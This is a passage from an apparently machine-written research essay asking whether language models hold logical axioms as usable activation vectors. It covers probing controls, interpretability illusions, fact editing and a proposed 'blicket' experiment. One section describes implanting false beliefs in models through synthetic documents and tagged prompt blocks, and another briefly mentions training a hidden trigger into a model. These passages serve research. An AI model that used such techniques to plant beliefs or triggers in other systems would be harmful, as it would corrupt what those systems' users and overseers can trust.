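A vector's content may also be recognisable only after an attention head has processed it. When Cheng and colleagues looked for the words closest to one of Gemma's refusal vectors, they found meaningless strings. After they multiplied the vector by the value and output matrices of particular heads, the closest words included "prohibition", "forbidding" and "never". A search of the residual stream for a recognisable axiom could miss it for the same reason.

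### Concepts that the model has to use itself

In concept injection, researchers add or swap a concept while the model runs, then observe what the model infers from it. Gurnee and colleagues did this by replacing "spider" with "ant" in Claude.

Their results show that an added vector can serve as a premise, although such swaps affect related questions unevenly. The vector supplied only the particular fact that the animal is an ant, which corresponds to "Tweety is a bird". The general fact about ants' legs, which corresponds to the axiom, stayed in the weights.

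Injection also depends on finding the right direction first. An alternative is to choose a direction and train the concept into it. An informal experiment did this with a small transformer that learned to complete equations such as "red + blue = purple". During training, one penalty pulled states towards the first coordinate axis when an equation was labelled "red", and another pushed all states away from that axis. Only about 0.12% of the training lines had labels.

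At first, every token in an equation that began with red moved towards the axis. Changing the penalty to concentrate on the states already nearest the axis mostly confined the effect to the word "red". Colours close to red lay partly along the axis, other colours stayed roughly at right angles to it, and the model's accuracy barely changed.

The network also arranged its colours in a cube of red, green and blue values without instruction, and it could mix pairs of colours that it had not seen together. It therefore learned something general about mixing. However, the experiment placed only the concept "red" on the axis, and the rule for mixing remained in the weights. The experiment also did not test whether changing a state along the axis changes the network's answers. The same technique might place an axiom's marker in a known location, but a marker on one axis would have no separate parts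 for "bird" and "can fly".

### Edited facts and their consequences

Fact editing changes a model's weights so that it gives a new answer about one thing, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. Kalajdzievski notes that these methods resemble his in structure but treat knowledge as a collection of separate entries to replace, outside any logical framework. Because the edit targets one answer, the model may not change its other answers to match what follows from the new fact.

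Suppose an edit changes a matrix from W to W + qpᵀ, where p detects "Eiffel Tower" and q replaces "Paris" with "Rome". A question about the tower's location activates p, and the model answers "Rome". To answer which language people speak around the tower, the model has to retrieve "Rome" first and then "Italian". This works only if "Rome" appears early enough for a later layer to supply "Italian". Otherwise the edited model may fail as Zhang and colleagues' small transformer did on two-step questions.

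When the model is asked which famous towers stand in Rome, it starts from "Rome", so p doesn't respond and the edit has no effect. When asked what a tourist can see in Paris, it may still mention the tower, because the edit didn't change the old connection from "Paris" to "Eiffel Tower". The edited model could therefore place the tower in either city, depending on how the question is worded. A person who learned that the tower had moved could work out the correct answers to both questions from that one belief.

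Even if the model drew every consequence of an edit, that would not settle whether an axiom can be a premise. "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" is a particular fact, and the model would again use general knowledge in its weights to extend it. Editing "every bird can fly" into "every bird can swim" in this way would only produce another rule network.

### Facts implanted through documents

Researchers can also add a false statement by training a model on synthetic documents. They have another language model write news articles, textbook passages and commentary that take the statement for granted, then train on those texts. This method gives them less control, because they don't choose where the statement is stored in the weights or what form it takes.

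*Believe It or Not* (2025) examines what makes this work. The researchers began with deliberately poor documents, which were vague, contradicted the imaginary world in which the fact was true, and contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]". They then had Claude improve individual features. Consistency with the imaginary world and direct statements of the fact mattered most, and realism and the apparent credibility of the sources mattered much less. Replacing technical terms with everyday words weakened the model's belief on some tests, especially one that gave it a highly technical description of the imaginary world.

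A person inferring a general truth from what they read would normally trust a textbook more than an anonymous post. The small effect of credibility suggests that training is less like weighing evidence and more like strengthening an association each time a document states it. Even if a fact enters the model this way, the association might still produce a state that many later computations can use.

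To find out whether the model infers anything from the axiom, one would have to test consequences that no training document mentions. This is hard because documents about an imaginary world are likely to spell out many of its details. Suppose a model trains on thousands of articles in which every bird can fly, and it then recommends a roof for a penguin enclosure. If one of the articles described such a roof, the model may have remembered it. The recommendation is evidence of inference only if the documents never mentioned penguin enclosures or anything similar. A model that learns a fact best when documents state it outright may also learn the fact's consequences from direct statements instead of inferring them.

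A fact in the weights is also hard to remove, which is a drawback in a premise. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a compromise. The researchers trained on 200 to 500 documents per fact and put the fact itself in a tagged block at the start of the prompt. They trained the model to predict the document after the block, in which the fact is true, but not the block itself. This rewards the model for treating what is in the block as true. They compared the method with 25 models, each trained without the block on 10,000 documents about a single fact.

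The tagged block worked better than stating the fact in a prompt to the original model. But the model tended to give up the fact when a user pushed back over several turns, and the models trained on a single fact resisted more strongly.

This is a weakness for someone who wants to implant a belief, but whether it is a weakness for a premise depends on what the user said. A reasoner who is supposing that every bird can fly should stop when told to stop supposing it, but not when asked, "Are you sure? Penguins can't fly." A model that abandons the statement in response to that objection is relying on its own estimate of whether the statement is true. The tagged block has one advantage over the other methods in this section. Its content reaches the model as tokens with their own states, and no outside program draws the conclusions, so the model's own layers have to derive whatever follows from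 the fact.

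## Experiments that would support or refute the claim

Researchers can seem to find an axiom in a model that doesn't use it, because the tools they fit to the model can produce some results by themselves. A good experiment on whether axioms can serve as premises has to avoid the known causes of this error.

### Probes that memorise

A probe may succeed by memorising its training examples. Suppose we train one to recognise general statements, and most of the training sentences about birds and fish are general. The probe then only has to recognise the words "bird" and "fish".

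Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring a probe's selectivity, which is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control task. In their main example, the probe reads each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stayed the same in every sentence, so "cat" might always be a preposition. A probe can only learn such labels by recognising each word and memorising its label.

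A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, which used random labels. A small neural network with 1,000 hidden units scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The network's high accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo, because the network did almost as well on random labels. Reducing the network to 10 hidden units lowered its control accuracy to 80.6% but its real-task accuracy only to 97.2%. Dropout, the most popular way to regularize probes at the time, did not reliably help.

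Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 points against 31.4).

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because they give a word like "love" one label, although it is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others. The paper argues that the control therefore rewards pure memorisation and doesn't resemble language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probing method that ranked last on selectivity but first on the paper's other tests.

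These objections are mostly about the choice of control, which should match the suspected shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), for example, probes predict whether patching in a state from a written chain of reasoning will succeed. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 of their main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

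The most likely shortcut for a probe meant to detect axioms is recognising words. To test for this, researchers could train a probe to distinguish "All blickets are red things" from "All red things are blickets", which contain the same five words, then test it on pairs of terms that were not in its training data. A probe that relied on memorised words would score about 50%. It could still succeed by detecting which term comes first, so the test should include "Only blickets are red things", which mentions blickets first but means that all red things are blickets.

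### Edits that use a dormant pathway

Interventions on activations can also mislead, because they can change the answer through a pathway that the model normally leaves unused. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) demonstrate this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with a very small network. It turns a number x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second value plus the third, so the output is always x. The first value contains x but does not affect the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it is zero for every input but would affect the output if it changed. The third carries x to the output.

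Suppose the input is 1, so the hidden state is (1, 0, 1), and we copy part of the state (5, 0, 5) from a run with the input 5. The difference between the states is (4, 0, 4). If we copy only what lies along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, we add (2, 2, 0) and get (3, 2, 1). The output is now 2·2 + 1 = 5, exactly as if this direction carried the number. In fact, the edit took a difference that the output ignores and used it to push the dormant value away from zero. (Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are somewhat artificial in this network, since rotating the axes makes the misleading direction look like the real one.)

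They found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone, where the right answer is "Mary". They trained a direction in one feed-forward layer so that patching along it would change which name the model preferred. The patch reduced the preference for the right name by 46.7%. Removing the part of the direction that doesn't affect the layer's output cut the reduction to 13.5%, and patching the layer's whole activation strengthened the preference by 8%. They found a direction with an even larger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers.

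Directions of this kind could also make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Makelov and colleagues argue that this explains why fact edits can work in layers that don't seem to store the fact. Likewise, a successful edit to "every bird can fly" would not show where the model stores that axiom, or that it stores it in one place.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that Makelov and colleagues define an illusion too broadly, because intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet the definition. They attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Whether or not these cases count as illusions, patching the whole activation is a useful check because it transfers only what the network itself computed at that location.

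*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) uses this check as a general standard. For small changes, changing a state by Δ changes the answer by about w·Δ, where w measures how sensitive the answer is to each entry. Suppose w is (1, 1) and Δ is (4, −3). Copying the whole state changes the answer by 1, but copying only the first entry changes it by 4, because the second entry's −3 is left out. A method trained to maximize the effect will therefore copy only the first entry.

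In one example, a small Qwen model judges a film review. A trained direction in the last state before the output moved the judgement about three times as far as replacing the entire review did. At one word in layer 10, a trained direction had 0.86 times the effect of replacing the review, while copying the whole state had about 0.10 times the effect. Most of the excess effect disappeared when the researchers trained directions to match the network's own effect instead of maximising it.

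Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream less prone to illusions than the inside of a feed-forward layer, but effects there can still be inflated. Their residual direction, which they regard as faithful, reduced the preference for the right name by 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole state. According to Tanyel and Ayvaz, a difference between two averages should show no such excess, to a first approximation and under some simplifying conditions. They tested patching rather than steering, so their numbers don't apply to added vectors, but their argument is a reason to prefer a difference between averages to a trained direction.

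### Maps that do the model's work

A researcher who suspects that an axiom lies along a curve may want a more flexible tool than a direction. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows what can go wrong with such a tool. The paper studies causal abstraction, in which researchers propose an algorithm and test whether the network carries it out. An alignment map translates the network's state into new coordinates, some of which stand for a variable in the algorithm. The researchers replace those coordinates with their values from another run, translate the state back, and let the network finish. The map succeeds if the output matches what the algorithm would produce after the same change to its variable.

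Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map may be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm can match any network that meets five conditions. Two of the conditions explain most of the result. Every input must produce a different state in each layer, so the map can in principle identify the input. Every possible output must also be reachable from some state in each layer, so the map can find a state that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. The map can therefore contain the whole algorithm, and the network only has to produce the output.

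This also happens in practice. On the task with Mary and John, flexible maps reached 100% accuracy in Pythia language models with random weights. Linear maps came close to perfect alignment only in a fully trained model that had learned the task. A researcher using a flexible enough map could therefore wrongly conclude that an untrained network reasons from "every bird can fly".

The usual remedy is to allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues point out that this presupposes how networks encode information, and it could miss an axiom that the network stores non-linearly. This risk may be small, because *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model representing a causal variable non-linearly. Another remedy is to repeat the analysis on an untrained copy of the network. If it works equally well there, the result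 comes from the map. Testing on new examples is not enough, since the maps that matched untrained networks also passed on examples held out from the maps' training.

### A test with an invented axiom

Memorising probes, trained directions and flexible maps all have enough freedom to create the result they are meant to detect. A more convincing experiment would use a vector that nobody has trained to produce the right answer, and an axiom that the model could not have learned. One candidate is "Every blicket is red", which can be worded as "All blickets are red things" so that the same words can express the converse, "All red things are blickets". The experiment should use hundreds of such axioms with different made-up words, partly because "blicket" appears in psychology papers.

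To get the vector, researchers would run the model on many short texts that begin with the axiom, and on the same texts with a neutral sentence in its place, such as "All wugs are tall things". In one layer, they would subtract the neutral sentence's activations from the axiom's, token by token, and average over the texts to get one difference per token. Adding these differences to the neutral versions of the same texts would nearly restore the axiom's activations, so the test needs new texts.

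Each new text would contain the neutral sentence, then a sentence about Tom, then "The colour of Tom is". Researchers would add the vector to the neutral sentence's tokens in half of the texts. Tom would be a blicket in half of the texts and a dax, an unrelated made-up thing, in the other half. The outcome z is the log-odds of "red" over "blue", so 0 means the two are equally likely and 2 means "red" is about seven times as likely. The numbers below are invented to show the results we would expect if the vector acts as a bias and if it acts as a premise.

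| Vector added | Sentence about Tom | z if the vector is a bias | z if the vector is a premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | Tom is a dax | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| none | Tom is a blicket | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| axiom | Tom is a dax | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| axiom | Tom is a blicket | 1.8 | 3.2 |

The quantity of interest is the interaction, which is the vector's effect when Tom is a blicket minus its effect when he is a dax:

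I = (z with vector − z without, blicket) − (z with vector − z without, dax).

This is (1.8 − 0.3) − (1.5 − 0.0) = 0 for the bias and (3.2 − 0.3) − (0.2 − 0.0) = 2.7 for the premise.

Measuring effects in log-odds matters because, in probabilities, a constant bias can look like an interaction. Adding 1.5 to a log-odds of 0 raises the probability from 50% to 82%, but adding 1.5 to a log-odds of 3 raises it only from 95% to 99%.

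Published experiments have used parts of this design. Schouten and colleagues changed whether a model accepted a premise, and McCoy and colleagues changed the roles of words in a statement. The experiment with blickets would supply a premise's content and test what follows from it.

### The converse and other controls

A positive interaction could still come from word association. The vector probably encodes both "blicket" and "red". If a later layer matches "blicket" with "Tom is a blicket" and copies "red", the model will answer "red" without using the fact that the rule runs from "blicket" to "red".

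The most important control for this reason is the converse, "All blickets are red." "All red things are blickets" implies that Tom is a blicket if he is red, but not that he is red if he is a blicket. The researchers would compute a vector for each sentence and test both inferences. For the first inference, they would compare the log-odds of "blicket" over "dax" given "Tom is red" with the log-odds given "Tom is blue." The interactions in this table are also invented.

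| Vector | Explanation | From "blicket" to "red" | From "red" to "blicket" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axiom | bound premise | 2.7 | 0.1 |
| Converse | bound premise | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Axiom | word association | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Converse | word association | 1.4 | 1.3 |

The model has to pass this test with written sentences first. If it reads "All red things are blickets" and concludes that Tom the blicket is red, it is making a logical error, which its vectors may reproduce.

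The written axiom's effect is also the most we should expect from the vector. If the written axiom produces an interaction of 4.0 and the vector produces 2.7, the vector reproduces about two thirds of the effect. A vector with a much larger effect than the written axiom would be suspicious, as were the trained directions that had a larger effect than the whole state.

The experiment also needs random vectors of the same length, added to the same tokens, as controls. Vectors for unrelated axioms, such as "All zups are square things", are a stricter comparison because they share the axiom's form and may make the model more likely to apply rules in general. A vector for "All blickets are blue things" should reverse the sign of the interaction.

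The researchers should choose the layer and the strength of the vector on one half of the axioms and report results on the other half. With 30 layers and five strengths, there are 150 combinations to try, and one could work by luck.

### Where to add the vector, and how to read it

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) gives some guidance on choosing a layer. Billa applied the model's final output step to the states of earlier layers and measured how often the correct word ranked first. The best score across layers predicted how well steering would work, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 over 24 concepts in each of five models. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, a vector for "Paris" redirected sentences about London when added at layer 22 but had no effect at layer 13. A trained probe was over 93% accurate in every layer, including early layers where steering had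 no effect, so accurate classification did not guarantee successful steering.

This is a problem for the blicket experiment, because a vector already aligned with the output for "red" can raise the score of "red" directly, as a bias does. The layers where ordinary steering works best may therefore be the least informative. Stronger evidence would be a vector in a middle layer that has a large effect when Tom is a blicket and no effect when he is a dax. Billa's failures in middle layers don't rule this out, because his vectors stood for answers and did not need a second premise.

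The experiment takes little enough compute to run in every layer. The answers are single words, as in Billa's tasks, and his main experiments took about four hours on one consumer graphics card.

Researchers could also try to find out what the vector represents. In *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained a copy of Qwen3.6-27B to write texts that strongly activate a given direction in the original model. Anyone can check whether a text does this by running it through the original. Given eight such texts and ten candidate concepts, another language model correctly identified the concept behind a steering vector for 95.8% of 334 concepts.

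In the blicket test, the choice would be between the axiom and its converse, which is much harder than telling two topics apart. The method has trouble with exact content. When De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained small additions to the model to react to a hidden trigger, 69% of the texts named the trigger if it was a theme such as "Norway", but none did if it was a three-digit code. The method also failed to activate 29% of features related to lists and tables, compared with 0.1% of features for topics. Its texts might well mention red blickets without showing which way the rule runs. De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained the method on one layer of one model, so a failure would be weak evidence against binding. A success would support encoding and binding, but would not show that the model uses the vector.

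### Harder inferences

The basic test covers only some of the six criteria for a premise, such as specific content and bound parts. Further versions would cover the rest:

- **New individuals.** Tom becomes "the thing in the third box" or someone with a name that appeared in none of the texts behind the vector.
- **Modus tollens.** The second premise is "Tom is not red", and the question is whether Tom is a blicket. The axiom's vector should favour "no", while the converse's vector should not. Word association would more likely favour "yes", because the vector makes "blicket" more prominent.
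- **Retraction.** A later sentence tells the model to ignore the first sentence, where the vector is. The interaction should shrink about as much as it does for a written axiom. A bias would remain.
- **Paraphrase.** A vector from "Whatever is a blicket is red" should behave like the original, and a vector from "Only blickets are red things" should behave like the converse.

A failure on any of these counts against the vector only if the model succeeds with the written axiom.

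Chains need two vectors, one for "All blickets are daxes" and one for "All daxes are red things". If Tom is a blicket, the model should favour "red" only when both are present. Each vector needs its own sentence to sit on, because adding two axioms at the same token can mix them up. Suppose the model uses tensor products with one role for conditions and one for consequences. The code for "blickets are red" plus "daxes are tall" is then

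blicket ⊗ a + red ⊗ c + dax ⊗ a + tall ⊗ c,

which is also the code for "blickets are tall" plus "daxes are red". An implication matrix, which binds each consequence directly to its condition, keeps the pairs apart. Adding both vectors at one token on purpose would therefore help to distinguish the two codes. Both vectors should come from texts in which the axiom was the first sentence, since a model that gives each sentence its own roles would otherwise avoid the confusion.

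### What each account predicts

The rival accounts of axioms make different predictions about the blickets.

| Account | Axiom's vector, Tom is a blicket | Converse's vector, Tom is a blicket | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single direction, read as a unit | the same shift as when Tom is a dax | another fixed shift, or none | an interaction for an axiom the model has never met |
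| Bound structure | a shift towards "red" that daxes don't get | no such shift | equal interactions for the axiom and its converse |
| Rule in the weights | no interaction without further training | no interaction | an interaction without further training |
| Curved geometry | a weak or erratic effect, though copying whole states works | equally erratic | a straight vector that works as well as whole states at many strengths |
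| Word association | a shift towards "red" | an equal shift towards "red" | a clear difference between the axiom and its converse |

More than one account can be right, because a model may handle new axioms and familiar ones differently. Even if the vector for blickets worked as a premise, "every bird can fly" might still be a rule in the weights. To test familiar axioms, researchers would have to find a candidate pattern and apply Evans's test, which means removing the pattern and checking whether performance drops on many tasks together.

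The encoding claim is hard to refute in its loosest form. If a model answers correctly because it has read an axiom, its activations must have carried the information, since a transformer has no other way to get it from an earlier sentence to a later answer. The stronger claim that one pattern corresponds to the axiom across contexts would be refuted if selective probes and vectors fitted to some wordings did not work on others, even though the model followed the axiom in all of them. For an unwritten axiom, it would be refuted if no such pattern appeared when the model's answers depended on the axiom.

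The binding claim would fail if the model treated the written axiom and its converse differently, but a pattern that identified the right words could not distinguish the two, whether researchers read the pattern or added it to the activations. The model would then have to represent the order of the words somewhere else.

Refuting the premise claim takes two results, because either one alone could have another cause. First, adding the vector would have to produce no larger interaction than the controls do, which could also happen if the researchers chose the wrong layer or strength. Second, removing the pattern while the model reads the written axiom would have to leave the model's conclusion intact. If the interaction fell from 4.0 to 1.0, and removing random directions left it near 4.0, the model would be relying on the pattern. If removing the pattern left the interaction at 3.9, the model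 might have a second copy elsewhere, so the researchers would also have to remove the pattern at every later token and layer. If the model still reached the conclusion about Tom, and adding the vector had also failed, the pattern would be a record of the axiom that the model does not reason from.
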